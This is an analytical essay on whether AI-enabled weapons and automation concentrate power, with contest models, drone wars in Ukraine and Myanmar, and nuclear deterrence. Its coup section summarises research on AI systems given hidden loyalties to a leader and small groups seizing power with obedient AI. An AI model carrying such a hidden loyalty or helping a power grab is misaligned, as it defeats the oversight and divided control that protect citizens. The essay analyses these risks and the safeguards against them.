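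Several of the model's assumptions favour concentration, including that each generation cares only about its own payoff. If the players are patient enough, equality at the highest level of power becomes the only stable outcome, because they only have to catch up once to benefit permanently. Governments that plan decades ahead may be closer to this case than Papazyan's families are. More equal outcomes can also last in a large society if the prize grows fast enough with the number of contenders, and a big enough shock can move a society from one path to another.

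The players also can't form coalitions or invest in production, though Papazyan suggests that adding these options to the model might counteract concentration. Coalitions probably matter most in world politics, because weaker states can combine against a leader. Outside intervention is harder to apply among states, because there is no outsider. Even within a society, Papazyan warns, anyone who intervenes becomes another player in the contest.

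### Whether AI helps the leader build the next lead

If today's AI models help researchers build better ones, a lead in AI could reinforce itself more directly than conquered land does. Suppose a follower makes the same progress as the leader, six months later. AI speeds up research for each of them at the same stage of development. The follower stays six months behind, but the leader's advantage grows because it makes more progress in those six months. The table assumes equal budgets and a ratio contest with r equal to 1.

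| Time for effectiveness to double | Leader's units compared with follower's | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times as effective | 59% |
| 6 months | 2 times | 67% |
| 3 months | 4 times | 80% |
| 1 month | 64 times | 98% |

To stop the leader's advantage from growing, the follower has to shorten its lag as fast as the doubling time falls. If effectiveness doubles every three months, the follower can be no more than six weeks behind. Copying therefore has to speed up as much as inventing does. Epoch AI's finding that open-weight models trail the frontier by a roughly constant time is only limited reassurance, because the same lag gives the leader a larger advantage when progress is faster.

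Ferguson reports that in June 2026 Anthropic said it was concerned that its models might be approaching unmanageable levels of self-improvement, and called for a pause in AI development. This could mean that Anthropic, which can watch the process from inside, believes AI is starting to speed up AI research. A more cautious reading is that it was warning about a possibility. Its concern doesn't show how much faster research has become, and a company may misjudge its own products.

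The work that AI can't do also limits how fast research goes. If AI did half of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go twice as fast. If it did 80 per cent, research would go five times as fast, and a six-month lead that once made the leader's units 41 per cent more effective would make them almost six times as effective. Partial automation can therefore matter, as long as the leader keeps the best research tools to itself. If it sells them, followers can use them to catch up.

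Ferguson thinks a pause would be unwise because rivals could easily hide software and training data, which makes compliance almost impossible to verify. A leader that suspects someone else is continuing in secret has a reason to keep going, even if it would prefer that everybody stopped.

Combat data can also help a leading army keep its lead. According to Ferguson, Ukraine carried out more than 800,000 successful drone strikes in 2025 and hit 180,000 targets in May 2026. Developers can use video from such strikes to train the software for the next drones. But an army gets this advantage by fighting, whatever the size of its country, so a rich state at peace may have to ask a poorer one at war for its data.

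### What nuclear weapons suggest

The United States had the only nuclear weapons from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949, but it didn't use those years to disarm everyone else. Nine states have them today. Nuclear weapons were expensive to develop and made destruction cheap, so one might have expected either a world monopoly or a large number of nuclear powers, but neither has happened.

A country with a modest arsenal can deter one with a much larger arsenal. Suppose a territory is worth 100 to an attacker, and one nuclear warhead would do 2,000 worth of damage to the attacker's cities. A 5 per cent chance that a single warhead arrives is an expected loss of 100, which offsets the entire gain from conquest. Building 5,000 warheads of its own doesn't reduce the attacker's risk unless they can destroy the defender's weapons before launch.

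High cost is only part of the reason so few states built nuclear weapons. Ferguson credits a US-led system that combined protection for allies with treaties and export controls. Protection gave allies less reason to build their own weapons, and the controls made it harder for other states to do so. He says no direct wars broke out between nuclear powers. He overlooks the 1999 fighting between India and Pakistan in Kargil, though neither country conquered the other.

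This history is better evidence against a world monopoly than for the safety of small polities. A few dozen cheap drones can't threaten enough damage to deter an attacker unless it has little at stake. AI-enabled weapons are harder to restrict than nuclear weapons because their parts are easier to hide than a nuclear plant, so more states are likely to have them. But each state would get less protection from them than from a nuclear arsenal.

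### Could AI disarm a nuclear state?

AI could weaken nuclear deterrence by helping an attacker find and destroy nuclear weapons before their owner can fire them, and shoot down the few that remain. Ferguson argues that if the United States had been able to send tens of thousands of AI-enabled drones a day against Iran, it could have found and destroyed many more mobile missile launchers. The same drones and sensors might also be able to hunt nuclear launchers, though Ferguson doesn't extend his argument to nuclear arsenals.

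The attacker would have to succeed almost completely. The table gives the chance that at least one warhead arrives, assuming each launcher carries one warhead and survives or fails independently of the others.

| Launchers destroyed first | Remaining warheads intercepted | Chance with 50 launchers | Chance with 200 launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 50% | 22% | 63% |
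| 99.9% | 90% | 0.5% | 2% |

With a threshold of 5 per cent, a strike would be acceptable only to the attacker in the last row. Destroying 99 per cent of the launchers would not be enough, even if the attacker's defences stopped half of the remaining warheads.

A nuclear state can respond by adding launchers, building decoys or moving its weapons to submarines. It can also use AI to watch for the sensors used to find its weapons. Most importantly, the attacker can't rehearse the real operation. If there is a 5 per cent chance that its whole method fails, perhaps because the defender has found a way to deceive its software, the risk of retaliation is at least about 5 per cent, however well the method should work in theory.

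The wars in Ukraine and Iran suggest that disarming strikes and missile defence are still far from this standard. Iran was still firing missiles shortly before the April ceasefire, despite weeks of heavy American attacks. Ferguson, who is optimistic about drone defences, says Ukraine has defended itself effectively except against ballistic missile attacks on cities. Better AI may narrow these gaps, but in neither war has one side completely disarmed the other's large missile force.

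A state that doubts its launchers would survive an attack may plan to fire them at the first warning. That would make an accidental war more likely, but it would not give the state's rival a monopoly of force.

A state that wanted a monopoly would also have to disarm every other nuclear power, preferably at the same time, because an attack on one would warn the rest. If it had a 95 per cent chance of disarming each of the other eight, and the outcomes were independent, it would have only a 66 per cent chance of disarming them all.

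## What rulers and their rivals gain when force needs few people

A government that wants to disarm its rivals needs people who will carry out the order. The models above leave out this step because they treat a state as a single actor. Rulers depend on soldiers to obey and on taxpayers to work and pay, and if enough of them refuse, the ruler has to give way. Automation reduces the number of people whose refusal matters.

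A hypothetical force has 200,000 armed machines. It needs 200,000 operators if each machine needs its own, but only 2,000 if one person can supervise a hundred machines. The country has 2 million people fit to serve, and 1 per cent of them would obey any order, including an order to fire on a peaceful crowd. With one operator per machine, those 20,000 loyalists could run only a tenth of the force, so the ruler would also have to recruit people who might refuse. With one operator per hundred machines, the ruler could staff the whole force with 2,000 of the loyalists.

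The ruler can also pay a small force much better. A budget of $2 billion a year comes to $10,000 for each member of the first force and $1 million for each member of the second. But an operator who walks out takes a hundred machines out of action instead of one.

Machines also need mechanics, programmers and people who move fuel and spare parts. If every hundred machines need twenty such people, the second force needs 42,000 people in total, more than twice the number of loyalists. War on the Rocks' *Automation Does Not Lead to Leaner Land Forces* (2024) argues that military technology is labour-intensive and often displaces people without eliminating the need for them. Severini (2026), in *War by Other Means*, describes a Ukrainian assault in December 2024 with no Ukrainians on the battlefield, though soldiers elsewhere piloted the machines. He thinks draft-dodging, desertion and mutiny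 will be "solved problems" once robots predominate. That seems too strong if tens of thousands of people still have to keep the robots working.

Support staff can bring down a government. In October 2025 an army unit in Madagascar called CAPSAT joined mass protests and urged the security forces to refuse orders to shoot. The president reportedly fled the country within days. DW's *Madagascar* (2025) notes that CAPSAT runs the army's personnel management, logistics and technical services, and is not a front-line combat unit. It had also backed the revolt that brought the same president to power in 2009. The protesters didn't inherit his powers, because CAPSAT's colonel announced three days after joining the protests that a council of officers would take over the president's role (Money for Madagascar, 2025). A team of drone mechanics might have much less influence than CAPSAT, which had armed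 soldiers and friends in the business elite.

### Why armies grew and then shrank

Armies began to need fewer people long before AI. Adams (2024), in *The rise and fall of armies*, tracks the share of the population in military service in ten European countries over a thousand years. The share rose for about 900 years, peaked in the early twentieth century and has fallen since. His data on up to 146 countries from 1816 to 2007 show the same rise and fall as incomes grow. The figures for earlier centuries are rougher because they rest on one scholar's estimates of wartime armies, which Adams scales to match the later data.

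In his model, two countries fight over their combined surplus in a ratio contest with r equal to 1. Each divides its people between soldiering and work, and workers produce food, military equipment and other goods. A poor country needs most of its people to grow food. As productivity rises, fewer people can feed everyone, so the army can grow. But a soldier could also be working, and the output a country gives up by putting that person in uniform rises with productivity. Equipment gets cheaper by comparison, so the country replaces soldiers with it:

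equipment per soldier = constant × Zᵋ

Z is worker productivity, and ε is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily equipment replaces soldiers. If ε is above 1, the share of people in the army eventually approaches zero, while spending on equipment stabilizes as a share of income. Adams estimates that ε is between 1.15 and 1.24.

Those values imply a slow decline, though Adams doesn't calculate its speed. Once the equipment share has settled, each doubling of productivity cuts the soldiers' share of the population by 10 to 15 per cent. With a constant population, shrinking a force from 200,000 people to 2,000 would take 28 to 44 doublings. The hundredfold cut in the example would therefore take machines that replace soldiers far more readily than past equipment did, and is not an extrapolation of the trend.

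In Noahpinion's *The future of war is the future of society*, the economist Noah Smith repeats a prediction he first made in 2013, that autonomous drones may one day be cheaper than infantry at any scale. His reasoning resembles Adams's, since he expects soldiers to become more expensive as earnings rise and societies value each life more.

Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, put more weight on particular inventions. They studied thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000 and found that railways made mass armies possible by letting states move and supply them. In the late twentieth century, precise long-range weapons made such armies less desirable. If they are right, a new weapon can change the size of armies much faster than income growth does.

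Adams's results don't show what happens to political rights when armies shrink. The governments in his model maximise their citizens' consumption, so they have no reason to fear their own soldiers or rob their own people. His modern data also leave out reserves and the civilian contractors who support the forces, so a country that replaces army mechanics with contractors appears to need fewer people even though it still depends on mechanics. More recently, NDU Press (2025) reported that the US Army had its smallest active force since 1940, but linked this to a recruitment crisis and expected people to keep fighting battles for the foreseeable future.

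### What rulers gave in return for soldiers and taxes

The idea that weapons shape political rights is ancient. In *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023*, Hariri and Wingender note that Aristotle associated cavalry with oligarchy and infantry with moderate democracy. They also cite the sociologist Stanislav Andreski, who argued that cheap rifles encouraged wider political rights by making mass conscription possible, and that tanks and aircraft later weakened this effect.

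Ticchi and Vindigni (2008), in *War and Endogenous Democracy*, explain how the bargain might work. A mass army fights well only if its conscripts make an effort, which officers can't fully monitor. The elite can promise conscripts a share of its wealth if they fight well, but they may suspect that it will break the promise after the war. The elite can make the promise credible by giving them the vote, since a democratic majority will redistribute wealth whether or not the elite still wants to. Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017) quotes a working paper by Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni on other ways to motivate soldiers. When states switched from mercenaries to conscripts, their elites began to provide public goods, took less for themselves and promoted a common national identity.

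An elite with a machine army wouldn't need to offer people rights in exchange for military service. It might not be able to take back rights already granted, though, because voters, courts and parties can defend them after the original reason for them has gone. Dozens of countries became democracies in the last quarter of the twentieth century, when mass armies were already in decline.

Taxes give rulers a second reason to look after their citizens, and AI could weaken that reason too. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) compares a state run largely by AI to a rentier state, which gets its revenue from something like oil instead of from taxing its people's work. A state that doesn't need people for its core functions may become less responsive to them, even if they still vote.

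Suppose schooling a group of children costs the state 10 and raises their lifetime wages by 40. With a tax rate of 30 per cent, the state gets 12 back, so even a ruler who cares only about revenue will pay for the school. If AI then does much of the work and schooling raises wages by only 20, the state gets back 6, and the ruler needs a reason other than revenue to build schools.

*Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on the use of AI models, applies the same comparison to a country that taxes AI capital instead of workers. Its claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. The Gulf monarchies have spent a lot of oil money on public jobs and subsidies for their citizens, partly to keep them content. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

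Oil revenue alone therefore doesn't make a government neglect its people. But oil never gave a ruler a reliable army, and fear of revolt still gives Gulf monarchs a reason to be generous. AI could supply both revenue and force, which would remove that reason as well. Automation strengthens a sitting government most when it reduces the government's dependence on people for both, and when the few people it still needs are easy to choose and well paid.

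### Rivals inside the government

When a ruler can rely on a few loyalists, those loyalists also become more dangerous, because a smaller force is easier to seize. Suppose a plot needs the help of 1 per cent of the operators, and each plotter has a 1 per cent chance of giving it away. With 200,000 operators, the plot needs 2,000 people and is practically certain to leak. With 2,000 operators, it needs 20 people and has an 82 per cent chance of staying secret.

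*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues more broadly that a group seizing power has always needed many others to cooperate, or at least to stand aside, and that their reluctance has been an important safeguard. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, the group no longer needs those people. The risk depends on whom the systems obey. Leaders could deploy AI that is loyal to them personally instead of to the law, or someone could give it a loyalty hidden from its users. A small group could also keep the most capable systems for itself. A head of state who refuses to leave office, senior military officers, or the leaders of an AI company might seize power in these ways.

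Before modern AI models existed, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) warned that military AI could let a small group rule by force without the cooperation of citizen soldiers. It also argued that AI designed to act on human values would be unlikely to stage a coup for an elite. Military AI could thus refuse orders, as soldiers can, if developers designed it to, but a ruler who wanted obedience would have a strong reason to ask for machines that couldn't refuse.

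The legal paper *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues the opposite, that AI will make dictators less secure in the long run. A government controls people by threatening to punish them, which doesn't work on software. Autonomous AI agents might break the law or undermine the regime, while unemployment adds to the number of disaffected citizens. *Algorithmic A-Legality* treats this failure of control as almost inevitable, but nobody has shown that it is. Disaffected citizens are also less of a threat to a ruler whose machines do obey. However, a shared software fault could turn every machine against the ruler at once, whereas some soldiers will usually obey even when others refuse.

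Private suppliers are also rivals, and they can do more than threaten to cut a customer off. Severini thinks power is moving from citizens to the firms that make the machines. He reports that SpaceX and the Pentagon haggled over subscription terms during the Iran war, and that the cost of each drone doubled. He doubts that nationalising such a firm would work, because its value lies in how fast it innovates and its staff could leave. He also cites Google, which left the Pentagon's Maven project in 2018 after its employees protested. This suggests that some power to refuse has moved to engineers, but Google's employees could resign without fear of prison, and a dictator might not give them that choice.

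Democracies can respond by dividing control. Suppose a coup needs the support of three separate commands, and each has a 10 per cent chance of joining. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all three join is 0.1 per cent. If all three use an AI model with the same hidden loyalty, dividing control gives much less protection. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend audits for hidden loyalties, access to advanced systems for more than one group, and rules against using AI for coups.

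Separate systems would avoid a shared flaw, but economies of scale make them expensive. Take the two generations of the invented drone, and suppose a government wants 10,000 units:

| Generation | Fixed cost | Marginal cost | One system | Three separate systems | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 100 | 1 | 10,100 | 10,300 | 2% |
| New | 1,000 | 0.1 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 100% |

Developing three separate designs instead of one would raise a government's costs by only 2 per cent with the old drone, but would double them with the new one. This safeguard therefore becomes harder to afford as fixed costs rise and marginal costs fall, and small democracies would find it hardest.

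Automation helps a rival inside the government when it commands the machines or maintains their software, and nobody else can check or stop them. A rival that already has its own army doesn't need advanced AI. Sudan's Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary force that had served the government, turned against the regular army in 2023. The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026) reports that the army gets drone technology from Turkey, Russia, Iran and Egypt, while the RSF gets it through networks linked to the United Arab Emirates. Drones killed at least 2,670 people in Sudan in 2025.

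### Armed groups and cheap drones

Insurgents and separatists can buy cheap machines too. The research group Armed Conflict Location & Event Data (ACLED) counts violent events around the world. Its *What's driving conflict today* (2025) lists 469 non-state armed groups that had used drones in at least one attack in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. Because a single attack is enough to be counted, the total is a better measure of how far drones have spread than of how much they have helped these groups.

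The number of attacks is also growing. The Guardian reports that ACLED counted 38 attacks in Colombia in 2024 and 149 in 2025, while the defence ministry counted 61 and 333. Most targeted police, army patrols and rival armed groups. In the Sahel region of West Africa, ACLED has recorded more than 100 cases of drone violence by the al-Qaeda affiliate JNIM since 2023.

Governments still play the leading part in violence. Their forces took part in 74 per cent of the violent events that ACLED recorded in 2025, the highest share since its coverage became global six years earlier. Wars between states, such as the one in Ukraine, account for some of that share, so the figure doesn't show that governments are beating rebels.

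The civil war in Myanmar is a better test, because both sides have used drones for years. After the army seized power in 2021, resistance groups had no aircraft and few heavy weapons. Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo (2026), in *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups*, attribute the rapid spread of drones among these groups to commercial parts, open-source knowledge and networks that shared what they learned. ACLED's *The war from the sky* (2025) records more than 2,100 drone strike events by resistance groups at over 600 locations, and concludes that drones contributed significantly to the groups' territorial gains.

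The army then caught up. Arnold (2026), in *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight*, describes how the army copied what worked for the resistance, with help from China and Russia. Kannan (2026), in *The Growing Drone Wars In Myanmar*, also thinks the rebels had the advantage only in the first phase of the drone war. The army jammed the resistance's drones and asked China to block the export of parts. By mid-2025, most resistance drones cost twice as much as in 2023, partly because China closed some border crossings and Myanmar's currency fell.

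The army's greater buying power widened the gap. Su Mon Thant, who wrote ACLED's report on the war, told DW in *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare* that while resistance groups try to get two drones in three months, the army can order a thousand from China at once. In a ratio contest, the doubled price hurts the resistance as much as halving its budget, which was already much smaller than the army's. A government with foreign support could make drones more expensive for its enemies, even though cheap drones had seemed available to everyone.

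Myanmar also offers some evidence that machines can make up for soldiers who refuse to fight. ACLED reports that soldiers often desert in combat, and that many captured soldiers choose not to return to the army after their release. Conscription, which the army began to enforce in February 2024, hasn't replaced the losses. Drones help fill the gap, but the army still needs people. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, attributes the territory the army has regained to targeted counteroffensives supported by mass conscription. According to The Star's *Human‑wave attacks and drones* (2025), conventional airstrikes, rather than attacks by cheap drones, remained the army's most frequent tactic in 2025, and drones increasingly found the targets. The resistance lacked the air defences to stop the strikes.

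### Destroying a government's control and replacing it

An armed group can damage a power station without being able to run one. The New Atlantis' *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State* argues that cheap AI-enabled drones will let small groups attack distant infrastructure. Fragile states might then lose control of some regions to warlords or companies. More capable states would respond with surveillance and stricter borders, and become stronger at home.

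The essay's two main examples are weak evidence for the power of small groups, because states with experienced intelligence services ran both operations. In June 2025, Israel attacked air defences with drones launched from inside Iran, and Ukraine attacked bombers with drones it had smuggled into Russia. The forecast that weak states will fragment while strong ones tighten control is more plausible, since an effective government can already watch its suppliers, tax its citizens and guard its infrastructure. It could also use those powers against peaceful opponents.

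In Myanmar, the ability to destroy does not easily give either side the ability to govern. ACLED doubts that the army's air superiority will decisively change the balance on the ground, because its troops are spread too thin. But the army's aircraft can destroy clinics, schools and markets in resistance-held areas, which makes it harder for resistance groups to build lasting administrations there.

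Cheap drones help rebels most when the government is slow to adapt, its soldiers are already reluctant to fight, and it can't cut off the rebels' supply of parts. The drones help still more if the rebels only want to keep the government out. Separatists who want a viable small state must also collect taxes and keep schools open while the government they left can still bomb them.

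## Why purchased machines do not become military power one for one

A rebel group or a government that buys drones also needs pilots, mechanics, vehicles and somebody to choose the targets, and these don't get cheaper when drones do. Most of the calculations so far leave out these costs. They divide a budget by a unit price and treat the result as force, so a tenfold price cut always produces ten times as much force.

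Suppose instead that a share a of an operation's cost can't be automated, and the rest becomes k times cheaper. Output per dollar then rises by a factor of:

1 / (a + (1 − a)/k)

Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program can run when only part of it speeds up. Its application to military spending here is new, and the values in the table are invented.

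| Share that can't be automated | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 100 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

When human work that can't be automated makes up 30 per cent of the initial cost (a = 0.3), a tenfold cut in the price of the rest multiplies output by only 2.7, and no such cut can multiply it by more than 3.3. After the first tenfold cut, the human work makes up 81 per cent of the remaining cost. A second tenfold cut would raise output by about a fifth, whereas halving the cost of the human work would raise it by two-thirds.

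A value of 0.3 is plausible for small attack drones. Steckler reports that Ukraine launches roughly 9,000 drones a day and trained over 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. If those were all its pilots, each would launch about 66 drones a year, worth about $38,000 at the estimated Ukrainian price. If each pilot cost the army about $16,000 a year, pilots would account for 30 per cent of the combined cost of pilots and drones. The true share is probably higher, because this estimate leaves out mechanics, vehicles and the crews of camera drones.

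A price cut that both sides share can change each side's chance of winning. Suppose two sides are equally strong, and machines become ten times cheaper for both. If the first side has an a of 0.3 and the second has an a of 0.1, the first side's output is multiplied by 2.7 and the second's by 5.3. In a ratio contest with r equal to 1, the second side's chance of winning rises from 50 to 66 per cent.

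The formula assumes that every operation needs a fixed mix of people and machines, which is more realistic over a few years than over decades. Adams's long-run estimates, in which equipment replaces soldiers fairly readily, imply no ceiling. With an elasticity of 1.2 and people starting at 30 per cent of the cost, output would rise 5.6 times at k = 10 and 37 times at k = 100. The ceiling is therefore probably temporary, though armies may take a long time to reorganise. If both sides face the same ceiling, it favours neither in a ratio contest. In a difference contest, it slows the growth of the stronger side's lead, which makes a single dominant actor less likely.

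### Data and judgement in war

The political scientist Jon Lindsay writes in *The More Dismal Science* that "military power is not a simple production function" (Lindsay, 2024). He and the economist Avi Goldfarb treat AI as a cheap way to make predictions, which for them includes filling in missing information, such as what an image contains. In *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2021), they argue that cheaper prediction raises the value of good data and of clear judgement about what to do with the predictions. An AI model can forecast rain, for example, but you still have to decide whether you would rather carry an umbrella or get wet.

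Companies often have good data and clear goals. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) gives the example of a ride-sharing service, which has standard maps, records of earlier trips and an obvious goal. Shared technical standards and enforceable contracts also keep its business fairly predictable. War is much less predictable, because enemies lie and change their methods, and allies, generals and politicians disagree about their goals.

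The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell list eight conditions that make a task suitable for machine learning. They include large sets of examples, clear goals and feedback, and a task that doesn't change quickly. Lindsay thinks only one of the eight, a tolerance for error, is fairly easy to meet in war, and even that doesn't hold for a nuclear operation or a hostage rescue. If AI speeds up war, as many people expect, the task will change faster and the software will go out of date sooner.

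The computer scientist David Parnas resigned in the 1980s from a panel on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for automated missile defence. He objected that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before it had to work. Military software usually becomes reliable because programmers repair it in the field, and the armed forces sometimes flew them to ships by helicopter. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

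The wars since 2022 support much of this argument. Both sides in Ukraine have used drones in a long war of attrition, and Ukraine still needs tens of thousands of pilots. Each side also tries to fool the other's sensors with inflatable decoys, fake bunkers and cloaks that hide body heat. Steckler finds that faster AI-assisted targeting let the United States strike more often in Iran but didn't bring strategic success.

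The same wars weaken Lindsay's argument about data, which stressed that wars are rare and that each is different. A war that lasts years, with a camera on every drone, produces a lot of training material. Guidance modules have also succeeded at a combat task, but the task is narrow because the pilot has already chosen the target. This fits Lindsay's more careful claim that automation works where people have turned a task into a stable routine.

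Brynjolfsson and Mitchell wrote their conditions before today's language models existed. One condition was that the task should not require long chains of reasoning based on wide background knowledge, but language models now handle such reasoning much better. But Steckler notes that AI agents are still not accurate or consistent enough for many high-stakes decisions.

The shortage of data is probably temporary for an army that fights long enough or has an ally that does. Disagreement about what a war is for will last longer, because better predictions don't settle it. This works against a single dominant actor, since a weaker opponent can move the conflict to places and methods that the dominant actor's software wasn't trained for. Lindsay warns that the opponent may attack civilians rather than fight robots, and cites evidence that militants under drone attack tended to commit more terrorism.

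Lindsay expects AI to work best in logistics, administration and intelligence, which resemble civilian office work, and in surveillance and censorship by a stable regime. A secret police force, for example, has years of records and knows whom it is looking for. If he is right, machines could strengthen a government against its own citizens long before they help it conquer a neighbour.

### Money and the ability to change

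In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that a state that wants to adopt a new way of fighting needs both the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and operates. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. A contest model combines these two requirements into one price.

Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, illustrates the second hurdle with the aircraft carrier. Britain's Royal Navy invented it in 1918, but the admirals in charge had spent their careers on battleships and saw it mainly as a way to launch planes that spotted targets for them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a mobile airfield that could attack on its own. Similarly, when Germany defeated France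 in 1940, both sides had tanks, radios and aircraft, but the Germans had a better way of using them together.

Better organisation can outweigh a larger budget. Suppose a large army has a budget of 100 but uses only 30 per cent of its machines' potential, while a small army has a budget of 40 and uses 90 per cent. Their effective forces are 30 and 36, so the small army wins 55 per cent of the time when r is 1. If the large army later learns to use 70 per cent, it wins 66 per cent of the time. The small army keeps its advantage only while its rival is slow to learn. Myanmar's army caught up with the resistance in much this way.

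Horowitz argues that leading armies have a particular reason to change slowly, because they find it hard to justify disruption when they believe they are already ahead. His example from 2018 is the US Navy, which funded a drone to refuel piloted jets instead of an armed, stealthy drone that could have done some of the jets' work. By contrast, rich countries with small populations, such as Australia and Israel, have a strong incentive to replace soldiers with machines.

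But being small doesn't guarantee flexibility. Horowitz cites research on the Irish Army after independence, which suggests that weaker armies often copy the structure of stronger ones even when it doesn't suit them. It also isn't clear what makes an organisation adaptable. In his work on terrorist groups, Horowitz measured adaptability by age, assuming that older groups are more rigid. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for historians and political scientists, proposed size instead. Their dispute was about suicide bombing, so it is only indirect evidence about armies. If size is the better measure, small polities have an advantage, but if age is better, a large new army may adapt just as well.

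How fast AI-enabled force spreads also depends on whether its best military uses have civilian counterparts. If they do, Horowitz expects many countries to catch up quickly, much as several countries competed in steel and chemicals in the late nineteenth century. If they don't, competition would stay among the leading powers. Image-recognition software has obvious civilian uses, but software that coordinates a whole battle may not. In a later essay, *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz expects AI's general usefulness to limit the advantage of moving first in most areas.

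### Why complex weapons are hard to copy

Gilli and Gilli (2018) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about advanced weapons in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*. Before the First World War, Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*. A century later, China struggled to match American stealth fighters, although it had far better access to foreign technology and used espionage on a large scale. Gilli and Gilli attribute the difference to the growing complexity of weapons.

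Mauro Gilli gave some examples in an interview, *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady, 2019). Impurities in a turbine blade, slightly wrong cooling holes or the wrong water for rinsing a weld can be enough to cause a disaster. Blueprints don't contain all the necessary know-how, because much of it exists only in the experience of thousands of engineers and skilled workers. Even a perfect component may corrode because of the metal next to it. China had worked on fighter engines since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in a decade, but its most advanced ones were still exploding in ground tests. (They may have improved since 2019.)

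In the entry model's terms, the follower's fixed cost is close to the leader's, and part of it is time that more spending can't shorten. This limit looks durable for jet engines, submarines and stealth aircraft. It favours incumbents abroad, because several leading states already have the experience. It would favour one dominant actor only if the same state stayed ahead in most of the important systems. Incumbents can also lose their advantage. Andrea Gilli warned that experience in weapons production is lost quickly when an industry stops using it.

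The argument works badly for simple weapons. In the same interview, Mauro Gilli said that earlier predictions of widespread drone warfare now looked "surreal", because drones were vulnerable, hard to build well and dependent on communications that most countries lacked. He was right about jamming, but the spread of cheap drones since 2022 has made the rest of his judgement out of date. A small firm's copy of Iran's Shahed drone shows how little experience some useful weapons require. The argument also does not apply to copying a trained AI model, though it may apply to building the next one.

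The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objects that Gilli and Gilli say little about the arms trade, which lets countries buy complex weapons they can't build. But buyers still face Horowitz's second hurdle. The United States agreed to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine in May 2023, and the first arrived in August 2024. Steckler reports that Ukraine needed several more months, and had crashes linked to pilot error, before it could fly them consistently.

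Horowitz's theory therefore implies that small, adaptable forces have their best chance with cheap weapons that change quickly. In a war that depends on the most complex systems, these forces need a supplier and enough time to learn to use them.

### Eight obstacles inside the US military

The United States is a useful test case because it has the most money, so a lack of funds can't explain its difficulties. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, sorted the obstacles to autonomous drones in the US military into eight groups, using his own experience and interviews with officials, manufacturers and Ukrainian soldiers. The table's third column follows his forecasts for a major war, and the last column is an inference about who benefits while each obstacle lasts.

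| Obstacle | Example | In a major war | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Visual navigation struggles in poor visibility | Eases, but hard problems remain | Small polities with many skilled pilots |
| Cultural inertia | Senior officers protected piloted aircraft | Fades after early setbacks | Small, adaptable polities |
| Bureaucratic processes | A drone programme had to use slow existing contracts | Eases quickly | Small, adaptable polities |
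| Political obstacles | Congress kept an old drone that the Air Force wanted to retire | Eases quickly | Small, adaptable polities |
| Industrial challenges | Manufacturers depend on Chinese parts | Lasts for years | Incumbents with their own factories, especially China |
| Testing | Switchblade drones weren't ready for jamming in Ukraine | Speeds up, but a minimum remains | Incumbents for complex systems |
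| Integration | Units received new drones without guidance on using them | Lasts for months or years | Armies that already have combat experience |
| Human oversight | Crews may need approval before they fire | Loosens, but doesn't disappear | Governments that accept fewer checks |

Steckler's account of Apache attack helicopters shows how the same army succeeded and later failed with a similar idea. In Iraq in 2006, a task force paired Apaches with drones and kept adjusting its equipment and methods. Its commander said this raised mission success from 80 per cent to as much as 95. From 2014 the Army paired Apaches with the Shadow, an ageing surveillance drone that took a long time to launch and couldn't fly in weather the helicopters could handle. Some units went to war without their Shadows. In 2021 the Army named Steckler's own squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for the squadron's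 commitment to the pairing. The Army continued the pairing until 2025, after spending hundreds of millions of dollars.

The Replicator Initiative met different obstacles. The Pentagon launched it in 2023 to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within two years. By the deadline in August 2025, it had delivered only hundreds of drones, most of them Switchblades at roughly $100,000 each. Officials told Steckler that the programme had to work through the armed services' existing contracts, and that one office managed the Switchblade's airframe and another managed its warhead.

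The bottleneck formula also applies to human oversight, with time in place of money. Pilots told Steckler that they waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. If AI cut the time needed to find a target from 30 minutes to three, the total would fall from 35 minutes to eight with a five-minute wait, but only from 90 to 63 with an hour's wait. Removing the hour's wait would save more time than better software, but would also remove a check against killing the wrong people.

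Steckler would keep some obstacles. The Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74 per cent in 2025, and he thinks this could put soldiers at risk or leave them with equipment they won't use. He gives the example of the B-29 bomber. The United States rushed it into production in the Second World War and lost more B-29s to engine problems than to enemy fire.

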